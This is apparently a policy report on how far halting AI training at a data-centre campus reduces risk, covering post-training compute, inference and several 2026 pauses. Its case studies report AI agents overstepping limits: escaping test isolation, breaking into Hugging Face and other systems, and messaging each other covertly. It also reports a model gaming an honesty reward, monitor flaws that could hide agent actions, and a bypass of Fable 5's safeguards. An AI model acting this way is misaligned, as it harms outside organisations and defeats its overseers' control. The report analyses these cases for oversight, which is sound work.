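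Post-training produced large improvements. During reinforcement learning, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while Composer 2, built on the same base model, scored 61.7%. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new skills or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model's average result and its best result over several attempts both improved, which suggests it learned to solve additional problems.

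Xiaomi also trained its models to attack software. The agent receives a program and a description of a known bug, and must produce an input that triggers that exact bug. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a bug into a working attack, the previous Pro model scored 0.2, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports 17.8 for the new one. Other stages of training also changed between the two versions, so reinforcement learning can't be credited with the whole gain. It is still worrying that a $2.6 million training stage could contribute to such a change. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips could repeat that stage in under six days.

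### Two weeks or two years on 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer has pretrained a base model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and officials halt work at its main campus before post-training begins. The developer still has 10,000 chips elsewhere, about 1% of Abilene's capacity. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so together they deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

If post-training takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, it needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which chips running at a combined 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second would finish in about two weeks. If it takes 50% as much, it needs 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same chips would need about two years. A halt of a few months would hardly affect the first plan but would be a serious obstacle to the second.

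An actual reinforcement learning run would take longer than this estimate, which is based on a speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% of peak for pretraining and fine-tuning, and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning.

| Post-training as a share of pretraining FLOP | At 40% of peak | At 20% of peak | At 5% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 days | 29 days | 4 months |
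| 10% | 5 months | 10 months | 3 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 years | 16 years |

The low efficiency comes mainly from generating the attempts. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from its memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB a second. If each weight takes up 2 bytes and needs two operations, a chip working on a single attempt would use only about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed. Working on hundreds of attempts at once lets the chip use each read for all of them. But every attempt needs its own memory, and Xiaomi's attempts average more than 100,000 tokens, which limits how many fit.

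Attempts also finish at different times, and some wait for a test program or another tool. To keep its chips busy, Xiaomi interrupts the slow attempts once enough others have finished, then resumes them in the next round. The chips have to repeat some calculations each time they resume an attempt.

DeepSeek's chip-hour total already includes this kind of inefficiency. If the developer in the example used 5.5% as many chip-hours for post-training as for pretraining, as DeepSeek did, its 10,000 chips would need about 80 days.

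The two-year figure can overstate the protection, since the developer doesn't have to finish the planned run. Suppose the run would have ended at nine times *C_mid* on Khatri and colleagues' curve, with *B* equal to 1. The first ninth of the run would then produce more than half of its total gain. On 10,000 chips at the original 40% of peak, that ninth would take 80 days. Whether the resulting model is dangerous depends on how much of the gain is needed to reach the capability level that worries officials.

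### Running reinforcement learning at several sites

A smaller developer site may have too few chips for the planned post-training, but several sites can share the work more easily than in pretraining. One group of machines generates attempts, another grades them, and a third, the trainer, adjusts the weights. In Xiaomi's run for the Pro model, generation accounted for 43.8% of the cost, grading for 12.7% and training for 43.5%. Generation and grading, together more than half of the total, could therefore happen away from the trainer.

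Little data has to travel from the generating machines to the trainer. Xiaomi's steps contain up to 3.7 billion tokens. At 4 bytes each, that is about 15 gigabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection can carry in 12 seconds. Tasks with many images need faster links, because the screenshots in one attempt can take up gigabytes. Sending new weights back to the generating machines takes about 27 minutes for a model with a trillion weights, but these machines can keep working with an older version. Epoch AI reports that they are often two to five steps behind. Pretraining can work with such delays only by using methods such as DiLoCo.

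Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, has demonstrated the approach with INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes (separate machines or groups of machines) contributed to the reinforcement learning of a model with 32 billion weights. About 80% of the compute went to generating attempts, and the rest went to training the model. In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised run of its kind. The model was small by frontier standards and had already learned to reason before the run began. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. The INTELLECT-2 run shows that the method works over ordinary connections, but it does not show that scattered machines can match a frontier campus.

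Halting a campus that only generates attempts slows such a run in proportion to the capacity it loses. Halting the trainer's campus stops the learning, but the developer has to replace only the trainer. If the run divided its compute as INTELLECT-2 did, that would take a fifth of the run's compute at a new site. Losing the grader can also interrupt a run, as when Xiaomi had to restart its Pro run after the grader became unreachable over the network.

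Developers can also divide post-training into separate runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training three specialist versions of one base model and then combining them. One version specialized in science and mathematics, one in programming with tools, and one in helpfulness and safety. Such runs could take place at different sites with no connection between them until the versions are combined. An order that covered only one site might stop the safety training but leave the programming run going.

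Some training uses the same machines that serve customers. Cursor puts checkpoints of its model into its product, derives rewards from users' interactions with them, and releases improved versions several times a day. In that case, stopping every machine that produces training data would also interrupt the service. Stopping the trainer and blocking the release of new weights would end the training while letting customers keep using the current version.

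### What to ask about the base model and the planned training

Before halting a campus to prevent post-training, an official should find out whether a capable base model already exists, either among the developer's older runs or among published models. Testing the raw model is not enough, so the developer should lightly fine-tune a copy, give it the tools it would have in use, and let it attempt the dangerous task many times. If it never succeeds, reinforcement learning will probably need a better base model or a series of easier tasks first. If it sometimes succeeds, compute may be the only remaining obstacle.

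The official also needs the planned size of the post-training in chip-hours, including generation and grading, because a percentage of pretraining FLOP can hide how inefficiently post-training uses chips. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips available elsewhere, and then by 24, gives the days the developer would need. With 10,000 other chips, a plan for 3 million chip-hours would take less than two weeks, so the order would have to cover those chips or the weights. A plan for 350 million chip-hours would take four years on the same chips. Even with 100,000 chips it would take almost five months, and the developer would find it hard to take that many away from customers quickly or quietly. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run suggests that developers also consider this stage worth stopping.

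## Models already in use

Each copy of a finished model runs as a separate job, so cancelling a training job at one campus leaves every copy running. Customers and the developer's own staff can keep using the current model while its successor's training run is halted. The staff now have existing models do part of the research for new ones.

### How few chips one copy needs

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The minimum for running it depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights. A model with one trillion weights, each compressed to one byte as is common for inference, needs 1 TB for its weights. A server with eight AMD MI300X chips has 192 GB of memory per chip, or 1,536 GB in total. It can therefore run the model, with 536 GB left for the intermediate results kept for each conversation.

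Training takes so many more chips mainly because it requires so much computation. A full 14 TB checkpoint of this model would fit in the memory of 73 such chips. But at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, those chips would take more than 500 years to complete a pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

If a halt frees 100,000 of these chips, they can hold 100,000 / 8 = 12,500 copies of the model. At two bytes per weight, a copy would need 11 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers, so the chips would hold 6,250 copies. Developers often spread a copy over more chips than the minimum to make it answer faster and serve more people at once. The number of copies is therefore only a rough guide to how much work the chips can do.

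### How a halt can increase inference

If an order cancels the training job but leaves the chips on, the developer can use them to run finished models. With storage that delivers 2 TB per second, as Meta's did for Llama 3, the campus could load all 12,500 copies in under two hours. If each copy served ten agents at once, the developer could run 125,000 more agents than before. For comparison, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

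A developer might not have useful work for that many agents, and a campus that has only trained models may lack the software to serve customers. But even a fraction of the freed chips could noticeably increase the developer's use of its existing models.

Whether extra copies of an older model matter depends on what officials fear. If they fear only what the finished run would produce, extra copies of a safe older model do no harm. But if they fear that existing models help attackers or speed up dangerous research, the halt could make matters worse.

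Officials can prevent this by requiring the freed chips to stay idle. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 days. Letting the developer use the chips to serve customers but not to run research agents would cost less, but it would require monitoring.

### Which orders reach which copies

People use a finished model in four main ways: through the developer's public service, through internal access if they work for the developer, through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or by running their own copy of published weights.

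An order to halt one training run stops none of these uses, and neither does a company-wide halt to training alone. The table therefore compares stronger orders: to switch off everything at a campus, to switch off every machine the developer owns or rents, or to withdraw a particular model.

| Use | Whole campus off | All the developer's machines off | Order to withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
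| Public service | Copies elsewhere continue | Stops | Stops |
| Internal use | Copies elsewhere continue | Stops | Stops only if the order covers staff |
| Cloud partners | Copies elsewhere continue | May continue on the partner's machines | Stops if the order covers partners |
| Published weights | Copies elsewhere continue | Others' copies continue | Hosting companies may have to stop, but private copies continue |

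A withdrawal order is the most precise of these measures because it can remove one model everywhere while the developer's other models keep running. But if the order forbids only "offering the model to customers", staff can still use the model for research. If it binds only the developer, a cloud company with its own copy may not have to act.

Models with published weights are the hardest to control. Barnett thinks that containing a catastrophically dangerous model would require monitoring even small clusters capable of running it, and that this might be prohibitively difficult. A government could order well-known hosting companies to remove a published model. This would inconvenience casual users but do little to stop an attacker who had already downloaded the model and owned a server.

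### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the US government soon shut down under an export law. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report and sent Anthropic an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June.

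The US government's order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

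A US official confirmed that the Department of Commerce had issued the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government did not publish it or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. Under that law, the department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

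All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8. The company did not mention any interruption to training in either announcement, or say whether American staff kept using the two suspended models. It also kept their weights, so it could restore the service without retraining them.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. The public had been without it for nearly 19 days. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer because Anthropic reopened its own platforms first.

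Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

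The order stopped deployment almost at once, including through the cloud partners, without anyone having to locate a chip. Its effect on the danger is much less clear. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, an attacker lost little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. And if Moonshot has published K2.7's weights, as it did for K2.5, no withdrawal order could remove that alternative.

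Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. It warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness of this kind would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. The government intervened in at least one other release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

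### Models that help build their successors

The ban on foreign employees restricted part of Anthropic's internal use of its models. Most halts of training would not affect internal use, and that omission matters more as models take on AI research.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on this work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic rated tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, the model "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it at least collaborated, performing large parts of a task under people's close direction.

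Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Its method relied on internal records, including Slack messages, and no standard exists for such measurements. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If those tasks had taken 26% of the total time and Claude now did them instantly, the research would go about 35% faster. Claude's help with other tasks would increase that gain, while the time spent supervising it and correcting its mistakes would reduce it.

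Outsiders have had difficulty checking the effect. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what the removed evidence meant.

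#### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better models may speed up research, which produces better methods and then still better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating when the supply of researchers, chips and data stays constant. They multiply three quantities:

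strength of the loop = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better methods on capability

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. The return to research, for example, compares growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute a given capability requires) with growth in research effort. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates, whereas below 1 the effect fades.

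To apply this to real models, they measure capability in points on an Epoch AI index. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is about 9%, based on reported productivity gains among engineers since coding agents appeared, but they think it has been growing.

A loop below the threshold can still speed research up considerably. Nine is 60% of 15, so in a simple version of the model, an improvement of 10% would lead to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, approaching a total of 25%. A developer could therefore gain a lot from internal use during a halt, even without runaway improvement.

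These numbers are weak support for any firm conclusion. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. An acceleration might also slow down and stop, because AI could quickly improve the parts of the process that are easy to test and then be held back by the parts that are not. Some gains are also limited, since a program that already uses a chip at half its possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

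Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume much more automation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and get a more dramatic result. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to growth without limit within six years. Claude leads 26% of one company's research, which is far from full automation, so the simulation has little relevance to a halt today. It would be much more relevant to a halt ordered after models had taken over most of the work.

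#### What a halt does to the loop

A better method makes models more capable only once someone trains a model with it. Halting training at every site therefore breaks the loop, although ideas can accumulate during the halt. The loop continues if only one site halts training, because the developer can use the new methods at its other campuses, especially in post-training, which may need few chips.

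The effect on research also depends heavily on whether the order covers experiments. Researchers usually test an idea by training small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If a halt had stopped only the final runs and OpenAI had moved their chips to experiments, it would have had about 11% more computing for them. Stopping the experiments too would probably have slowed research much more, even if internal use had continued, because the agents could not have tested many of their ideas. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

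An official could also restrict internal use directly, for example by forbidding the developer to use existing models to design new ones. But existing models can also help with safety research. During a sample week in July, Anthropic gave about 6% of its research computing to safety work, or 12% of the part that AI-led research used. If a halt is meant to give safety researchers time to catch up, it makes sense to let them keep using their agents and stop other agents.

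### When the halted campus also serves customers

A site halt interrupts use of a finished model if the campus runs copies of it, the order stops those copies by cutting the power or withdrawing all the machines, and the developer has too little spare capacity elsewhere.

OpenAI is a rough example. By the figures given earlier, it has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, of which Abilene would account for about 60%. If Abilene shut down, about 680,000 would remain. If serving customers normally takes a third of the original total, or about 570,000, OpenAI could keep the service running at its other campuses, but research there would slow because only about 110,000 would be left for training, experiments and internal use.

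Now suppose that customers need half of the total, or 850,000 chips. Even if OpenAI stopped everything else, the remaining chips could meet only 80% of demand. Customers would notice slower answers, tighter limits or a switch to a smaller model. Both shares are assumptions. Demand also varies with the time of day, so a shortage might appear only at busy hours.

Developers can already ration access to a model. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic limited subscribers on several of its plans to using half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After a sudden loss of capacity, a company could impose similar limits and prioritize its largest customers or its own researchers.

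Cutting capacity is a poor way to stop misuse. An attacker who needs only a few answers a day may hardly notice, while a hospital or software company that depends on the model could lose much of its service. To stop the misuse, officials should order the developer to withdraw the model or suspend the attacker's account. To stop only the training run, they should leave the serving machines on. If they must cut power to the whole campus, they should first find out how much of peak demand the campus serves and how much of that the other sites could absorb.

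## What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Anthropic paused part of its training over the summer and later postponed its next pretraining run. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again, and no government ordered any of these pauses. The US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in June, but that order applied to a finished model, and H.R. 9917 was still a bill.

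The companies stopped certain kinds of work, such as reinforcement learning on particular models, at every site where they were doing that work. These pauses were broader than a halt at one site, and moving a run to another campus would not have got around them. The pauses are therefore a good test of whether stopping training removes a danger at all.

| Pause | Work that stopped | Length | Work that continued |
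|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Tool-using inference in research clusters, then RL on models meant for release | Two weeks for the RL; until 28 August for the largest planned run | Smaller runs, evaluations, existing products |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal inference on its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests with AI agents, existing products |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments, cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Lower-risk training, existing products |
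| Anthropic, winter | Start of the next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, existing products |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. The models were supposed to stay on isolated machines, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from a research model that it never intended to release.

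The danger was a model doing harm during a test. A test is inference on existing weights, so halting a pretraining run, at one campus or all of them, would have left the agents running. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in, when a security alert led staff to the agents' activity in its own networks. Shutting down the agents' machines on 11 July could have stopped them much sooner. But the agents had also gained control of programs on other companies' servers, and those servers would have needed a separate clean-up.

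OpenAI had already interrupted the tests once, when heavy agent activity crashed an internal service on 4 July. Security staff closed one weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Another OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people leading the July repair did not know what those messages meant. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. An official should therefore require the developer to find the cause before restarting.

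Stopping reinforcement learning in May might have done more. The behaviour first appeared in RL runs that month. As one run went on, agents probed the systems around their tasks more often, and the training reinforced this. If OpenAI had stopped that run in late May and gone back to an older checkpoint, it might have had a model less inclined to break into outside systems. Some danger would have remained, because agents running an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack, though in a smaller role.

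The company might also have prevented the attack without halting anything. The test had 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. In a later experiment, adding the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT made such break-ins less frequent, in the best case by a factor of 100 or more.

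### What OpenAI paused and what it kept running

OpenAI's first measures addressed the danger most directly. It stopped frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then reviewed the affected work piece by piece and restarted what they judged safe.

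The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models intended for release. The model that led the attack was not one of them, and the attack was already over when the pause began. The pause kept other models from training with tools in environments that OpenAI had just learned were unsafe. That was a good reason to pause, but the pause is not evidence that halting training stops an attack.

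On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

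OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research". Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned RL run was on hold, and OpenAI's products stayed available to customers.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Six days would be very short for the largest RL run OpenAI had planned, so the hold presumably delayed a later model.

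The company describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. The models meant for release lost two weeks of reinforcement learning. A run large enough to need its own campus is expensive to delay, although OpenAI could use the chips for other work in the meantime. The new monitoring will keep using extra compute, equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. If 10,000 chips are generating attempts for an RL run, monitoring them would take about 2,000 more.

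### The 30-minute rule

The attack also led OpenAI to adopt a rule for pausing suspicious activity. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated checks. These examine what the agent did and, where available, the reasoning it wrote down beforehand. The rest of the procedure works like this:

1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up worrying activity.
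2. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive.
4. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring is compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools. The rule is useful because the activity stops whenever staff remain unsure, and they don't have to prove that a model is dangerous, which could take days.

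The two half-hours can add up to an hour. That delay would have been short enough in July, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It could be too long in a faster attack. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 360 in an hour, and a test can involve many agents at once. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

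The rule is also only a company's instruction to its own employees. An official can't enforce it, but could copy its deadline and its treatment of doubt into an order or into the conditions for restarting a halted run.

### The September escape

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have prevented it. OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other training, evaluation and tool-using inference on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

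This time, stopping training did stop the behaviour, because the agent's actions were part of the run and the model was learning from them. Shutting down the campus would also have worked if the machines running the agent were there. The July agents were being tested, so they could have continued even if the company had halted all its pretraining runs.

OpenAI's kill switch may have failed during the September stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it did. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before restarting. An official should therefore ask a developer to demonstrate a working shutdown command during an ordinary week rather than rely on a written description.

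OpenAI's incident report, cited by TechSpot, links the wider pause to the escape on 20 September. The dates fit, since the Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. The public heard about the pause only around the 25th, when nearly half of it was over. Outsiders could easily misread the reason for it because of when it was announced. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites during the summer.

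During the pause, OpenAI tested its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of restricted research environments, so at least some agents were still using tools. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. These results support the decision to pause other runs as well as the affected one, because those runs could otherwise have continued in environments with similar weaknesses.

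Before the restart, OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, whose maintainers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or easy for the monitors to notice.

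The direct loss was 11 days of frontier reinforcement learning (RL) and internal use. That would delay an RL run planned for 100 days by about a tenth, plus the time needed to repeat any lost work. OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This delayed a release, and that delay could end before or after training restarted, independently of the pause.

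### What METR and Redwood had and had not verified

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a summary of a review they had done inside OpenAI. The review had ended almost six weeks before the September escape, so it was not a check of the September fixes. Readers could mistake it for one because OpenAI announced the restart to the public a day after the summary came out.

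According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers worked from 21 July to 11 August with access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. This matters for the 30-minute rule because people can't respond in time if the system doesn't send an alert.

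OpenAI told the reviewers, METR and Redwood, that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified those patches. Their review also can't show whether OpenAI's later changes would prevent another escape like the one in September.

OpenAI received a 61-page report of the review, but the public has only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers expect future reviews to be more open. An official deciding whether a halted run may restart would need the full report and a second visit after the repairs.

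### Anthropic's higher-risk training environments

Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents in tests. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computer systems during tests run by another company, which had mistakenly left an internet connection open. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026, and KTVU attributed both to cybersecurity testing.

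Halting Anthropic's training runs would not have stopped any of the Claude incidents. Pausing cybersecurity evaluations could prevent further incidents, and Anthropic paused outside evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that both had resumed with new protections. The company asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that the test machines are isolated, confirm that each task has a solution, and end the exercise if a model goes beyond its instructions.

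The company also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks a model trains on, together with the tools and grading for them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of these environments. Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them, and adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward a model for evading it. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, which suggests that the pause had affected a large part of it. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed a better classifier.

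This pause addressed two dangers. A model could do harm during training, as OpenAI's did in September, or it could learn habits that would make it dangerous later. Anthropic tested the second possibility by training a model on 80 real environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had behaved less badly before this training. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and doesn't think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour. Still, the result is a good reason to stop training on faulty tasks even when no agent has escaped.

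A site halt is a clumsy way to deal with this problem because it would stop training in sound environments as well as faulty ones, and the developer could still use the faulty ones at another campus. An order that identifies the faulty environments would let most training continue.

Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem in February with much less disruption. During reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview, engineers noticed the model addressing notes to a nonexistent reviewer and adding disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a checkpoint from before it had learned these behaviors, changed the environments and resumed training. They lost three days of training, and could go back only because they still had the older checkpoint.

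In April, the company froze changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system that manages them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Some of these had stayed in training too long because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false positives. The same mistake could defeat OpenAI's 30-minute rule, particularly if staff receive many false alarms and get used to dismissing them.

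Anthropic has not said how much its summer pause delayed any model. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so any delay to that model was probably short. Axios also mentions that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the pause did not cause this. According to Anthropic's post, that effort began in April, and most teams had met its goals by early summer.

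In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a halted model is safe to restart, unless the audit includes situations like the one that caused the halt.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

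The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was the only one of these measures aimed at pretraining. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it did not affect the availability of Anthropic's current models. The delay did not follow any particular incident. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects that included alignment.

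The dangers here were theft of the weights and a more capable model that might not do what its developers intended. Waiting addresses both for a while, but the benefit lasts only if the company's defences improve before training begins. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Fixing that many took a lot of work, but the number doesn't measure how many could have led a thief to the weights.

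A developer also loses less by postponing a run than by stopping one midway. It loses no training progress, has no checkpoints to guard, and can plan other work for the chips. Anthropic still gave up at least six weeks while competing closely with other developers.

The delay did not affect existing models, so Anthropic took other steps for those. UNN reports that Anthropic postponed full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended general release of new ones. The 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors does not apply to alignment, security and safety work.

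Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The commentary on techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Its author still believes Anthropic changed its schedule. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. To confirm the delay, an official would need access to the company's job records, or an evaluator inside the company who had seen the plan before it changed.

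## How long the delay lasts and what would extend it

Even a halt that fully stops training at the site may only postpone the capability that officials fear. Training methods keep improving, so a smaller cluster can eventually produce an equally capable model. Rival developers have large campuses of their own and may produce one sooner.

### When a smaller cluster is enough

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* every year, a cluster one-tenth the size of the halted one can do an equivalent run in the same number of days after

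wait in years = log 10 / log *g*

At 3× a year, the wait is 2.1 years. It doubles for a cluster one-hundredth the size.

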